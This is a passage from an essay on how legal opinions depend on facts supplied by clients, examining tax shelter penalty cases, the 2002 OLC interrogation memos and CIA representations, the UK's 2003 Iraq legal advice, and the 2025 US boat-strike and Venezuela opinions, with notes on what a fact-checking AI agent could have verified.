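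Other taxpayers have lost protection over statements they could easily have checked. The Tenth Circuit cites Crispin, who told a law firm that nobody had given him promotional material about his shelter when he had received some, and Kerman, who affirmed that he had reviewed the economic substance of his transactions although he had not. An agent could probably find a promoter's brochure in an inbox quickly. Blum's error may also have defeated his claim against KPMG for more than $100 million. A federal trial court held that the penalty ruling barred him from arguing that he had relied on the firm's advice, and the Tenth Circuit declined to say whether that was correct.

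### The profit that Long Term Capital said it expected

Long Term Capital Management ran a hedge fund from Greenwich, Connecticut. Its partners included Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who won the 1997 Nobel Prize in economics. In *Long Term Capital Holdings v. United States of America* (2004), the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut considered a $106,058,228 loss that the fund claimed on its 1997 tax return.

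The loss came from preferred shares that a company called OTC had contributed to the fund in exchange for a stake. OTC's earlier leasing deals had supposedly given the shares a basis about a hundred times their value. OTC later sold its stake to Long Term, which would allow Long Term to claim any loss on the shares. On 30 December 1997 the fund sold some of them for $1,078,400 and claimed a basis of $107,136,628.

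Scholes told his partners that opinions from two law firms would protect them from penalties. Shearman & Sterling's opinions covered the basis of the shares, and King & Spalding's covered what happened to that basis inside the partnership. Both firms wrote that the tax treatment "should" hold, a higher level of confidence than KPMG's "more likely than not". Scholes did not read the Shearman & Sterling opinions, and Merton did not read either firm's.

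King & Spalding delivered its written opinion in January 1999, nine months after the fund filed its return. The opinion's representations and assumptions included a statement that Long Term had expected "a material pre-tax profit" from OTC's investment after all related fees and costs. The opinion also stated that Long Term had made such a profit, excluding a $1.25 million settlement with James Turlington, the tax lawyer who had brought it the idea. Mark Kuller, who co-wrote the opinion, testified that he had worked out the expected profit in his head and discussed it with Long Term's tax director. The judge found no record of this from the time and concluded that Long Term had not proved it happened before the filing.

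She then did the calculation herself. Long Term charged investors 2% a year for management and a quarter of any remaining gain. At the 30% return she thought reasonable to expect, the fees would be 9% of the investment a year (2% plus a quarter of 28%). OTC's stake was $5.34 million for the first three months and $10.34 million for the following year, so the expected fees were $1,050,750. The table deducts the main costs from Long Term's expected income. The amounts are the court's, and the balances are calculated from them.

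| Item | Amount | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on Long Term's loans to OTC | +$787,883 | $787,883 |
| Price OTC paid for options to sell its stake | +$121,000 | $908,883 |
| Management and performance fees | +$1,050,750 | $1,959,633 |
| Shearman & Sterling's opinions | −$513,332 | $1,446,301 |
| King & Spalding's opinion and hourly fees | −$525,650 | $920,651 |
| Consulting fee to Babcock & Brown, the bank that introduced OTC | −$1,200,000 | −$279,349 |
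| Payment to Turlington | −$1,250,000 | −$1,529,349 |

The judge also counted a special distribution of several million dollars to Scholes, a bonus for the tax director, and about $1.2 million of profit that Long Term gave up by lending money to OTC instead of investing it directly at almost the same risk.

After the legal fees alone, the deal still shows a profit of $920,651, but either the consulting fee or the payment to Turlington would turn that into a loss. For the first, King & Spalding assumed that Babcock & Brown's services were worth what Long Term paid for them. For the second, it assumed that before the end of 1997 Long Term had not expected to pay Turlington anything beyond his normal hourly fees.

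An agent that only added up invoices would therefore have missed the problem, because it also needed to know what the two payments were for. Some of the evidence was in Long Term's own files. Long Term had signed the consulting agreement on the day OTC made its second contribution, and the agreement did not require Babcock & Brown to do anything in particular. The judge decided that the agreement was a disguised fee for the tax benefits. He also found that the tax director had promised Turlington fair compensation before OTC's contributions. In a May 1997 draft letter to Turlington, Long Term's general counsel was already discussing the disputed fee. An agent reviewing the opinion in 1999 could have compared that letter with the assumption and seen that they conflicted.

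The calculation also depends on which deals it includes. Long Term wanted to count its fees from a separate $50 million investment that Babcock & Brown made through UBS. The judge estimated those fees at $5.4 million for 1996 and 1997, which would turn the table's final loss into a profit of about $3.9 million. She refused to include them because the claimed tax losses came only from the OTC transaction, and a company cannot give one deal economic substance by attaching a profitable one to it. Which deals to count is a legal question, so an agent that reports a profit or loss should list the deals it included. A lawyer can then see whether the total depends on that choice.

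The court rejected the argument that the legal opinions gave Long Term reasonable cause, and upheld both the 40% and the 20% penalties.

### A taxpayer the court believed

David Jump, a St. Louis businessman, owned the towboat company American Boat. In 1998 one of his boats struck a bridge, and its barges broke loose and hit a floating casino with 2,000 people aboard. The casino stayed afloat, but a worse accident could have cost Jump far more than his insurance covered. He went back to Erwin Mayer, a lawyer his banker had sent him to two years earlier for estate planning, and Mayer advised him to move the boats into a separate company.

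Mayer also added a tax shelter to the plan. Two of Jump's companies borrowed US Treasury notes and sold them for about $30 million. They passed the money to American Boat, along with the obligation to buy the notes back, and American Boat did so within days. The actual loss was $15,213.86. Jump's companies counted the $30 million but not the obligation when they calculated the basis of his 18 towboats. The basis rose from about $3.3 million to $31.6 million, which allowed much larger deductions.

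Mayer wrote an opinion that the shelter was lawful. Like KPMG's opinion for Blum, it relied on a business purpose and a reasonable expectation of profit. American Boat later accepted that the shelter was invalid, but the trial judge cancelled the penalty and the Seventh Circuit agreed.

Several facts separated Jump from Blum and made it reasonable for Jump to treat Mayer as independent. Jump had gone to Mayer for help with a real business problem, and nobody had marketed a shelter to him. He paid a flat fee that also covered the reorganisation. He had the opinion when his accountants prepared the returns. Two accounting firms raised no objection, and one of them, Deloitte, told him it had used the same strategy for other clients.

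The false assumption about profit needed a different answer. The trial judge believed Jump's testimony that he "thought as a part of this that he could make some money". A person can be honestly mistaken about whether an investment might make money, but Blum could hardly have been mistaken about whether he had reviewed one. The appeal judges deferred to the trial judge's view of the witness, though they called the case close and said they might have decided it differently.

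Jump's other statement, that his companies had transferred the money to give American Boat start-up funding, was weaker because American Boat could not use the $30 million before it had to replace the notes. An agent with access to the brokerage account could have seen this immediately, and once it told Jump, he would have had reason to know that the statement was untrue. A taxpayer might therefore prefer that his agent not check the records.

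A taxpayer would usually be unwise to tell an agent to ignore his own account statements. Under the regulation, the most important factor is the effort he made to work out the tax he owed, and that instruction would suggest he made little. Penalty protection also matters only if the claimed deduction fails. A taxpayer who learns of the problem before filing can leave the deduction out and owe no penalty on it. The Seventh Circuit was judging what Jump should have known in 1998, and it doubted that similar reliance would be reasonable after a decade of publicised scandals. A judge could likewise expect more of a taxpayer whose agent already had the account open.

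## The 2002 interrogation memo and the facts supplied by the CIA

In 2002 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) supplied the facts for a legal opinion on whether its officers could use physical force on a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, without committing the crime of torture. Zubaydah had been seriously injured in the firefight that led to his capture that March.

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the part of the Justice Department that advises the president and federal agencies on the law, gave the opinion. According to the Office of Professional Responsibility's *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009), an internal ethics review, OLC's opinions bind the executive branch, and courts will never review many of them. OLC told the CIA orally on 24 and 26 July 2002 that the agency's interrogation plan was lawful, and confirmed the advice in a secret memo on 1 August.

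### What the memo took as given

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002) begins by stating that the CIA supplied the facts and, as the lawyers understood it, had no facts to the contrary. The memo limits its opinion to those facts and adds, "If these facts were to change, this advice would not necessarily apply." The representations that follow mostly concern four subjects.

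| Subject | What the CIA told OLC | Part in the legal conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Zubaydah was the third or fourth man in al-Qaeda and helped plan the September 11 attacks | None directly |
| Withheld information | The interrogation team was certain that he was hiding plans for attacks | None directly |
| Health | Doctors were treating his wound, and he had no mental condition that made lasting harm likely | Supported the finding that he would suffer no prolonged mental harm |
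| Techniques | Officers would choose from ten, for 30 days at most, without substantial repetition, and had tested nearly all of them in military training | Supported the findings on physical pain and on mental harm |

The federal torture statute covers acts specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering. Mental suffering counts only if it is prolonged and comes from one of a few listed causes, such as a threat of imminent death. OLC accepted that waterboarding was such a threat. Interrogators would tie Zubaydah to a sloping bench and pour water over a cloth on his face, making him feel that he was drowning. The lawyers still thought the technique lawful because they expected no prolonged mental harm, which they took to mean harm lasting months or years. They based that expectation largely on the military's experience of using the technique on its own trainees.

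The similarity to military training was therefore a material assumption, as was the limit on repetition. The lawyers wrote that because the CIA would not repeat the techniques substantially, there was "no possibility" that repetition would cause severe physical pain.

Zubaydah's rank mattered much less to the legal conclusion. The statute has no exception for important prisoners or for prisoners with secrets, so OLC's reasoning would apply equally to a junior member of al-Qaeda. Rank and secrets did matter to the CIA's decision to use force at all. They could also matter to OLC's suggestion, in a companion memo of the same date, that necessity might justify methods the statute would otherwise forbid.

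The Office of Professional Responsibility concluded that John Yoo, the main drafter of the companion memo, had intentionally failed to give candid and thorough advice, and that Jay Bybee, who headed OLC, had been reckless. Both men objected, and the Justice Department did not adopt the misconduct findings (Margolis, 2010, *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct*). The dispute was about OLC's legal analysis, which is a separate problem from the facts the CIA supplied.

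### Facts that were doubtful when the CIA stated them

Much of the later evidence about those facts comes from a study that Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee finished after nearly six years. They concluded that the CIA had routinely given Congress and the White House "extensive inaccurate information", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate report says CIA torture methods yielded no useful intelligence* (2014). Republicans on the committee disputed the study in *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues). The CIA (2013) had already replied to the committee, accepting that it had mismanaged parts of the programme but denying that it had deliberately misled others.

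According to the committee, CIA officers knew before OLC issued the memo that the only source for describing Zubaydah as al-Qaeda's third or fourth man had retracted the claim. The CIA Inspector General's *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004) still called him the most senior al-Qaeda member in US custody at the time of his capture. An AI agent that checked his rank in 2004 against this review, the most thorough available, would still have found him described as a senior member. In 2006 an internal CIA report acknowledged that the agency had miscast him as a senior leader, according to India TV's report on the committee's study.

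The claim that Abu Zubaydah was hiding attack plans is harder to test, because there is no record of what a prisoner knows. The CIA had believed since his capture that he knew of specific future attacks, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Declassified Narrative* (2009). But agents of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) questioned him first, and the committee's *The Interrogation of Abu Zubaydah* (2014) reports that he told them he wanted to cooperate and then gave them information that the CIA later called "important" and "vital". The committee also found that he never revealed the next attack or named any operatives inside the United States. That is what one would expect if he did not know, though he might also have known and kept quiet.

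A better question for an agent to ask would have been how the interrogation team became certain. People told the CIA Inspector General that the agency had very little hard knowledge of what particular al-Qaeda leaders knew, so its analysts speculated about what a prisoner "should know". If he did not answer, headquarters assumed that he was holding back. A prisoner who knew nothing would therefore look the same as one who was resisting, so the team's certainty was weak evidence for the fact OLC recorded.

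The Inspector General and the committee also differ over what the interrogations achieved. The Inspector General credited Zubaydah with helping to identify Jose Padilla, an American suspected of planning a radioactive "dirty bomb". The committee said it was inaccurate to attribute that information to harsh treatment. Both could be right, because Zubaydah could have given the lead before the harsh treatment began. The treatment's effectiveness does not determine whether it was torture.

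OLC relied on an assessment of Zubaydah's mental health that CIA staff had made from interviews, his diaries and intelligence reports. A document list released with the CIA Inspector General's review includes a draft psychological assessment dated 24 July 2002, the day OLC first told the CIA that the plan was lawful. An agent could have asked whether the final version matched the draft, though the date does not show that the assessment was wrong. The CIA's medical office told the Inspector General that nobody had consulted it when the agency first weighed the risks and benefits of the techniques.

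### Evidence about the waterboard

A careful reader could find gaps in the memo's evidence on the waterboard from the memo alone. The evidence came from the military's Survival, Evasion, Resistance and Escape (SERE) programme, which trains American service members to withstand capture and interrogation. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) cited figures for 26,829 students in the Air Force version of the course. Of these, 4.3% had contact with psychology services, and 3.2% of that group left for psychological reasons, or about 0.14% of all students. But the official whose memorandum OLC cited had experience of every proposed technique except the waterboard and the insect that interrogators planned to put in a box with Zubaydah. The figure is therefore little evidence about the waterboard, the technique that worried the lawyers most.

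For the waterboard, OLC relied on a second training official, who knew of no lasting harm in ten years, and on oral reports from the CIA's psychologists. The CIA also told the lawyers that the services other than the Navy had dropped the technique because it was so successful, not because of any harm. The Inspector General wrote that they had dropped it because of its "dramatic effect" on students. Both accounts could be true, since a technique that makes every student give in has a dramatic effect, but the Inspector General's account should have prompted someone to ask what the effect was.

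The comparison with trainees had another weakness, because a trainee knows that the instructors are on his side and that the course will end. OLC's lawyers recognised part of this difference when they wrote that a prisoner would not know about the medical precautions around him. They used this to show that he would fear death, but did not ask whether it also made the training record a poor guide to lasting harm.

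### Facts that changed and conduct that departed from the description

The memo describes the interrogation team as certain that Zubaydah was withholding information. Even if the team was certain on 1 August, it came to regard him as compliant during that month and wanted to stop, according to a senior officer whom the CIA Inspector General interviewed. Officials at headquarters still believed he was holding back and pressed the team to continue. Senior officers decided to resume waterboarding him. Officials sent to assess him watched the last session and reported that further waterboarding was unnecessary.

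By then the team was no longer certain, so a fact stated in the opinion was no longer true. Whether OLC's advice still applied is debatable. The legal conclusion did not depend directly on what Zubaydah knew, but the lawyers had limited their opinion to the facts as stated. The statute also requires intent, and officers would find it harder to defend their purpose once their own team thought the prisoner was cooperating. An agent that had confirmed the team's certainty on 1 August and did not check again would have missed the change.

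The interrogators also used methods that the CIA had not described. OLC understood that they would apply water in a controlled way, usually from a canteen cup or small watering can, while a damp cloth restricted the prisoner's breathing for 20 to 40 seconds. The Inspector General's staff watched videotapes and saw interrogators continuously pouring large volumes of water onto a cloth over Zubaydah's mouth and nose. One of the psychologists acting as an interrogator admitted that this differed from the training and explained that the CIA's version was "for real". The CIA's medical office considered the military's experience so different from the CIA's practice that it was almost irrelevant. If that is correct, OLC lost its main reason for expecting no lasting harm.

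The best-known discrepancy is how often interrogators used the waterboard. The CIA had told OLC that repetition would "not be substantial", because the techniques lose their effect after several uses. The Inspector General found that interrogators applied the waterboard to Zubaydah at least 83 times in August 2002. In March 2003 they applied it 183 times to Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, an al-Qaeda leader.

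The two offices used the word "application" differently, which affects how to read those counts. The Inspector General counted every pour of water, however brief, and most of Zubaydah's 83 pours lasted less than 10 seconds. In the memo, one application could last up to 20 minutes and include several pours with pauses for breath. If a pour and a pause together took a minute, 20 pours would fit into one application, and 83 pours into five. A defender of the CIA could argue that five applications were not substantial repetition. The Inspector General nevertheless concluded that the use of the waterboard on both men had departed from the written opinion, and the change in the amount of water does not depend on how applications are counted.

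A check before the operation could not have found any of this, because no water had been poured yet. Someone had to compare the conduct with the description during the interrogation. An agent reading the daily cables could have counted the repetitions, but OLC had not said how many would be substantial. The agent would have had to ask the lawyers for a number, preferably before the first session.

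### Who had the contrary records

| Date | Record | Holder | Could OLC have learned of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2002 | Zubaydah's statement that he wanted to cooperate | FBI and CIA | Yes, by asking the FBI, which is also part of the Justice Department |
| August 2002 | Videotapes, logs and cables about the waterboard sessions | The interrogation site, which sent cables to CIA headquarters | Only through the CIA |
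| November and December 2002 | A CIA lawyer's report that the tapes showed no deviation from OLC's guidance | CIA's general counsel's office | Yes, but it would have reassured OLC wrongly |
| May 2003 | The Inspector General's comparison of the tapes with the logs and cables | CIA Inspector General | Only through the CIA, which received the finished review in May 2004 |
| 2006 | Internal report that the agency had miscast Zubaydah | CIA | Only through the CIA, after OLC had already replaced the memo |

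For most of these dates, OLC could not have found out alone, but the CIA could have told its lawyers. The CIA was in regular contact with the Justice Department, so it had a secure way to pass on a correction. It had also assured OLC that it held no contrary facts, which gave it a strong reason to report any that turned up. According to the introduction to the Senate committee's narrative in the Congressional Record (2009), OLC's lawyers "did not operate in a vacuum", because legal officials elsewhere in government took part in the approval. OLC could have asked those officials too.

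The CIA lawyer who watched the tapes in late 2002 compared them with the August memo and with the reports to headquarters, a task that someone might now give to an agent. He found no deviation from either. About six months later, the Inspector General's staff used the same tapes and found that the technique differed from the one described in the memo. An agent that relied on the lawyer's report would have treated the question as settled. It would have done better to go back to the recordings and describe in its own words how the water was poured before comparing that description with the memo.

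Even the recordings were incomplete. Some tapes were blank or broken, and the Inspector General identified a 21-hour period, including two waterboard sessions, that the tapes did not capture. The CIA destroyed the tapes in 2005. The Office of Professional Responsibility also learned that most of Yoo's emails were unrecoverable, which limits what anyone can establish about what the CIA told him. An agent should report gaps like these, because finding no contrary evidence means little when part of the record is missing.

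### The oral approval of 2003 and the memos of 2005

The CIA went back to the Justice Department on 29 July 2003, when its director and general counsel briefed senior officials on the expanded use of the techniques. According to the general counsel's note, Attorney General John Ashcroft confirmed that the department approved, including of repeated use of the waterboard. The CIA Inspector General wrote that officials had told Ashcroft of 119 uses on one person. Only Mohammed had undergone more than 83, and the Inspector General's figure for him was 183. If the officials meant him, the figure they gave Ashcroft was 64 too low.

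The approval was also oral, and the Inspector General noted that the CIA had neither sought nor received a signed update of the 2002 opinion. CIA lawyers had an unsigned, undated paper that extended the reasoning beyond Zubaydah, and they said OLC had drafted much of it. An agent asked to rely on either approval would have had trouble confirming what OLC had agreed to or which facts it had known.

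In May 2005 OLC replaced the memo with two new ones, one on the individual techniques and one on their combined use. Both again concluded that the CIA could use the techniques without violating the torture statute. A third memo later that month dealt with the international ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, which the 2002 memo had not addressed.

In the memo on individual techniques, OLC acknowledged the Inspector General's finding that interrogators had used the waterboard more often, and with more water, than the CIA had described. It then approved the technique under new limits that drew on advice from the CIA's medical office. Interrogators could use the waterboard on at most five days in a 30-day period, with at most two sessions a day. Each session could include at most six pours of 10 seconds or longer, and pouring could total at most 12 minutes in 24 hours.

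These limits changed the description that future conduct had to match. An agent with access to a session log could check each limit, whereas whether repetition was "substantial" would have been a matter of judgment. But the new memos could not show that the earlier sessions had matched the earlier description, and OLC still depended on the CIA to report accurately what its interrogators did. By the CIA's account, it waterboarded nobody after March 2003, so the new limits were never tested in practice.

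An opinion can also lapse because the government withdraws it. On 22 January 2009 President Obama barred federal officers from relying on any Justice Department interpretation of interrogation law issued between 11 September 2001 and 20 January 2009. An agent that found the 2005 memos after that date would have needed to check whether they were still in force, even if their facts were accurate.

### Acts inside and outside the guidance

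Interrogators also used methods that OLC had never considered. Around the end of 2002 a CIA officer racked an unloaded handgun near the head of Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, another prisoner, to frighten him, and later revved a power drill while al-Nashiri stood naked and hooded. The officer had not asked headquarters for permission. The Inspector General referred the case to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute in September 2003. The Office of Professional Responsibility recommended in 2009 that the department reconsider some of its decisions not to prosecute abuse.

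Attorney General Eric Holder reopened the criminal inquiry on 24 August 2009, as Chambliss and colleagues record. He said the department would not prosecute people who had acted in good faith and within OLC's guidance. One reason is that the torture statute requires a specific intent to cause severe pain. OLC had advised that a person who honestly believes no such pain will result lacks that intent, and that relying on experts is evidence of such a belief. It would also be obviously unfair to prosecute officers for doing what the government's own lawyers had told them was lawful. Jack Goldsmith, who later headed OLC, described its power to interpret criminal law as "effectively an advance pardon" for borderline acts.

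Officers who went beyond the described techniques could not rely on such advice. An unapproved act was not necessarily a crime, and the inquiry ended in 2012 without charges. But a jury had already convicted a CIA contractor of assault for beating a prisoner at a base in Afghanistan in 2003. The prisoner died, and the contractor had neither the training nor the authority to interrogate anyone.

The repeated waterboarding is harder to classify. It went beyond the written description, and the attorney general approved it only afterwards, apparently based on an incorrect count. An officer who had read the memo in March 2003 would have had good reason to stop and ask after the first few sessions, while an answer could still have changed what he did.

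The officer with the handgun had discussed his plan with a colleague at the site, and a colleague had consented to his use of the drill. OLC's advice still did not cover the threats, because OLC had limited its opinion to the facts before it and nobody at the site could extend it. Similarly, a supervisor who tells an AI agent to go beyond what an opinion describes may have authority over the agent, but the lawyers have not advised on the new act.

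## Opinions on the use of force whose key fact came from the country's leader

The CIA supplied the facts about Abu Zubaydah to another department's lawyers. Lawyers advising on the use of force abroad may instead take the decisive fact from the prime minister or president who has to give the order, or let that leader determine it. An agent asked to act on the opinion may then find that the only source for the assumption it wants to check is the most senior person it works for.

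### The letters of March 2003

In early 2003 the British government wanted to join the United States in invading Iraq. The UN Security Council had authorised force against Iraq in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and had made disarmament a condition of the 1991 ceasefire. In November 2002, resolution 1441 gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply. Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in Iraq's weapons declaration, together with a failure to cooperate fully, would be a "further material breach", which the Council would assess. The British government argued that such a breach revived the 1990 authorisation, so the Council did not need to vote again.

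Lord Goldsmith, the Attorney General and the government's chief legal adviser, came round to this argument slowly. According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), chaired by Sir John Chilcot, he told Tony Blair, the Prime Minister, in mid-January that military action would need a further resolution. By the end of February he thought a "reasonable case" could be made without one, and he put this in writing on 7 March. In the same advice he warned that the government would need hard evidence of Iraq's non-compliance, and that the views of the UN's weapons inspectors would be highly significant.

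The armed forces and the civil service wanted a clearer answer, because a lawyer can have a reasonable case and still expect to lose. Goldsmith then advised that, on balance, the "better view" was that military action would be lawful without a further resolution.

That conclusion depended on a breach by Iraq. On 14 March David Brummell, the senior official in Goldsmith's office, wrote to Blair's private secretary, Matthew Rycroft, that strong evidence of Iraq's failure to comply was an essential part of the legal basis. He added that Goldsmith understood it to be "unequivocally the Prime Minister's view" that Iraq had committed further material breaches, and asked for confirmation because this was a judgment for the Prime Minister. Rycroft replied the next day that it was Blair's "unequivocal view". He repeated the wording of paragraph 4 as the reason and cited no inspection report or intelligence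 assessment.

Brummell had said that strong evidence was essential, but he then asked only for Blair's view. Blair's answer was a representation by the client. It also came close to restating a legal conclusion, because "material breach" is a legal category, while whether Iraq left something out of its declaration is a question of fact.

On 17 March Goldsmith published a short answer to a parliamentary question, saying it was plain that Iraq had failed to comply. Readers could not tell from it that this finding came from the Prime Minister. The Cabinet saw this answer but not the longer advice of 7 March, in which Goldsmith gave arguments on both sides and warned that hard evidence would be needed. The invasion began on 20 March.

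### What the records of the time contained

Much of the evidence on Iraq's cooperation was public. On 7 March Hans Blix, who led the chemical and biological weapons inspectors, reported to the Security Council that Iraq had become more cooperative and was destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range. He also said that these steps, taken three or four months after the resolution, could not count as the "immediate" cooperation the Council had demanded. He expected verifying disarmament to take months. Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the nuclear inspections, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

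The intelligence was weaker than ministers made it sound. Thornton, writing for the Institute for Government, quotes the Inquiry's finding that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which drafted the government's assessments, should have told Blair about the limits of its evidence. The assessed intelligence "had not established beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons or trying to develop nuclear ones.

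An agent that took the assumption to be "Iraq has banned weapons" would have checked the wrong fact. Paragraph 4 was about declarations and cooperation, and a country with no weapons can still obstruct inspectors. Blix's remark about immediate cooperation gave Blair real support on the second of these, but the declaration was harder to judge. It mainly stated that Iraq had no such weapons left, and search teams found no stockpiles after the war. Iraq had not fully accounted for its old weapons, but nobody in London could be sure in March whether the gaps concealed anything.

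Blair's view was therefore defensible, at least in part, but he did not record how he had reached it. In his statement presenting the findings, republished by the New Zealand site Scoop, Chilcot said the "precise basis" for Blair's decision was not clear. He thought the decision was so grave that someone should have asked Goldsmith for written advice on how Blair could make it without a majority in the Security Council. The Inquiry also noted that the two letters did not mention the inspectors' views, which Goldsmith had called highly significant a week earlier. Blair had neither requested nor received considered advice on the evidence. The Inquiry thought a committee of senior ministers should have examined the question and reported to Cabinet.

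The Iraq Inquiry called the circumstances in which the government decided it had a legal basis for war "far from satisfactory". It did not rule on whether the war was lawful, which it thought only a court could do. Blair accepted responsibility "in full" in the Tony Blair Institute's *Statement in Response to The Report of the Chilcot Iraq Inquiry* (2016).

Suppose that on 16 March a defence planner in London had given an AI agent the legal advice and asked it to draw up deployment orders. The agent could have found the inspectors' reports within minutes and listed the passages for and against each half of paragraph 4. It could not have decided whether the failures were serious enough to revive an authorisation from 1990, because that was the contested legal question. But it could easily have noticed that the file contained a conclusion about Iraq's conduct and no document explaining it.

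### The opinion on drug boats

On 25 July 2025 President Trump authorised the US military to use force against "foreign criminal groups" that his government had designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered lethal strikes on vessels suspected of carrying drugs. The first strikes came on 2 September in the Caribbean. OLC issued its opinion on the strikes on 5 September, according to *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a ruling by the federal judge who is deciding whether the public may see the opinion.

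The people who carried out the first strikes therefore could not have read the finished opinion. OLC may have advised orally before then, as it did for the CIA in 2002. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Argue Trump Orders Have 'Murdered Over 210 Civilians'* dates the opinion to July, but the judge's date is more reliable because he had the court record.

By the end of September 2026 the military had killed at least 234 people in 70 strikes, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo on 'Cold-Blooded Murder'*. The government has not published evidence that establishes who they were or what they were carrying.

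The opinion is still secret, so its factual assumptions are known only indirectly, and some accounts are much firmer than others. The New York Times, citing unnamed people, reported in late 2025 that the opinion opens with a long list of claims from the White House, including that the cartels are deliberately trying to kill Americans and destabilise the hemisphere. The Guardian, citing unnamed people familiar with the argument, reported that the lawyers reasoned that cartels are waging armed violence against the security forces of US allies such as Mexico, and that cocaine pays for it. The cocaine would then be the target, and the people on board would be enemy casualties or collateral damage. The Guardian noted that there was no immediate public evidence for the premise.

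OLC's later opinion on Venezuela, which the government did release, supports part of this. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* quotes a passage from it about the boat strikes, in which the lawyers wrote that the law of armed conflict allows the killing of civilians who take part in hostilities "such as by assisting in war-sustaining activities". Just Security rejects this reading of the law because helping to pay for a war is not fighting in it. But the passage suggests that OLC treats drug trafficking as a way of sustaining a war.

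| Claim about the boat-strike opinion | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| OLC issued it on 5 September 2025, after the first strikes | A federal judge's ruling |
| The Pentagon treats it as the law governing the strikes | The same judge's finding |
| Its theory is that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug traffickers | Members of Congress who have read it |
| It treats trafficking as a war-sustaining activity | An inference from the released Venezuela opinion |
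| It opens with White House claims about the cartels | Unnamed people, through the press |
| Cocaine money pays for armed violence against allied states | Unnamed people, through the press |
| It protects those who took part from prosecution | Press reports, repeated by the plaintiffs |

If the Guardian's sources are right, the legal conclusion depends on three facts: that cartels are fighting allied governments, that cocaine is funding the fighting, and that the boat is carrying cocaine for one of those cartels. OLC could assume the first two for the whole campaign. It could not have known the third for boats that had not yet sailed, so someone has to establish it before every strike.

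It isn't clear that anyone checks whether each boat carries drugs. Common Dreams reports that, according to Senator Tim Kaine, officials briefing Congress did not list the presence of drugs on a boat among their targeting criteria. Hegseth's order reportedly did not require the military to identify any individual before attacking. Relatives and experts have disputed the official account of the dead, some of whom were reportedly fishermen. A defender of the strikes might answer that the real criteria are classified, or that the military establishes what a boat is carrying in some other way. But if Kaine and the Guardian's sources are right, the military does not require that a boat be carrying drugs, which is the one fact about each boat that the lawyers' reasoning depends on.

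Official announcements do not supply the missing confirmation. Just Security records Trump's post about the strike of 15 September 2025, in which he called the dead "confirmed narcoterrorists" who were carrying illegal drugs. An agent searching for confirmation would find that post and many news stories repeating it, and should count them all as one representation.

Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama Signed Off on Deadly* reports that the first attack included a second strike, which killed two survivors clinging to the wreckage. Representative Jim Himes, who saw the video, said the military's own manual did not permit the strike. Nothing public shows whether OLC considered shipwrecked survivors. An assumption that a boat is carrying drugs for an enemy would not obviously cover two people in the water after the boat has been destroyed.

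### Trying to see the opinion

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and another rights group asked for the opinion on 15 October 2025 and sued on 9 December. On 30 September 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected two of the government's grounds for secrecy, that the opinion was internal deliberation and that it was confidential legal advice. He reasoned that officials had cited the opinion so often, and the Pentagon had followed it so closely, that it had become the department's "working law", which an agency may not withhold on either ground.

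Engelmayer left open a third ground, the presidential communications privilege, which protects confidential advice to the president. The government can lose it by circulating the advice beyond the president's close advisers. He ordered the government to give him the opinion privately, along with a sworn list of everyone who had seen it, when and why. The government handed over the opinion but objected to the list. On 27 October he called its arguments baseless and refused to withdraw the order.

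The government filed a further declaration and brief on 10 November, according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. The ACLU answered on 20 November that the privilege does not apply (Kalmbacher 2026, *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses for withholding OLC*). The judge had not ruled by then. In November the Justice Department also used the privilege to withhold its legal analysis of the jet that Qatar gave to Trump, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*.

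The Office of Legal Counsel has published opinions on lethal force before, and its *OLC FOIA Electronic Reading Room* includes two from 2010 on killing Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American member of al-Qaeda in Yemen. Few people can compare the boat-strike opinion with the facts until the government releases it or loses the case. The Pentagon's general counsel has sworn that only senior officials and their lawyers, with a need to know, have had access to the department's copy. Members of Congress have also read the opinion, and the ACLU quotes one senator who thought it "broad enough to authorize just about anything".

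Officers further down the chain of command must act on the opinion without seeing what it assumes. Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield* explains that an officer must obey orders but refuse patently illegal ones, such as an order to murder a civilian. An OLC opinion removes this dilemma by shielding those who rely on it, as OLC opinions did for the CIA's interrogators. An AI agent helping to plan a strike would be in a similar position. Its operator could tell it that OLC had approved the campaign, and the agent would have no way to find out whether the approval depended on what the boats were carrying.

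### The Venezuela opinion of December 2025

On the night of 2–3 January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him away for trial. OLC had written an opinion for the National Security Council's legal adviser on 23 December. The Justice Department released a heavily redacted version on 13 January (Pompilio, 2026, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*). T. Elliot Gaiser signed it, and also signed the boat-strike opinion, according to a bar complaint against him.

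The question was whether US domestic law allowed the president to send soldiers to help law enforcement remove Maduro by force. Under OLC's test, a president may use force without Congress's approval if it serves an important national interest and does not amount to "war in the constitutional sense". The lawyers judge whether an operation is war in this sense from its nature, scope and duration.

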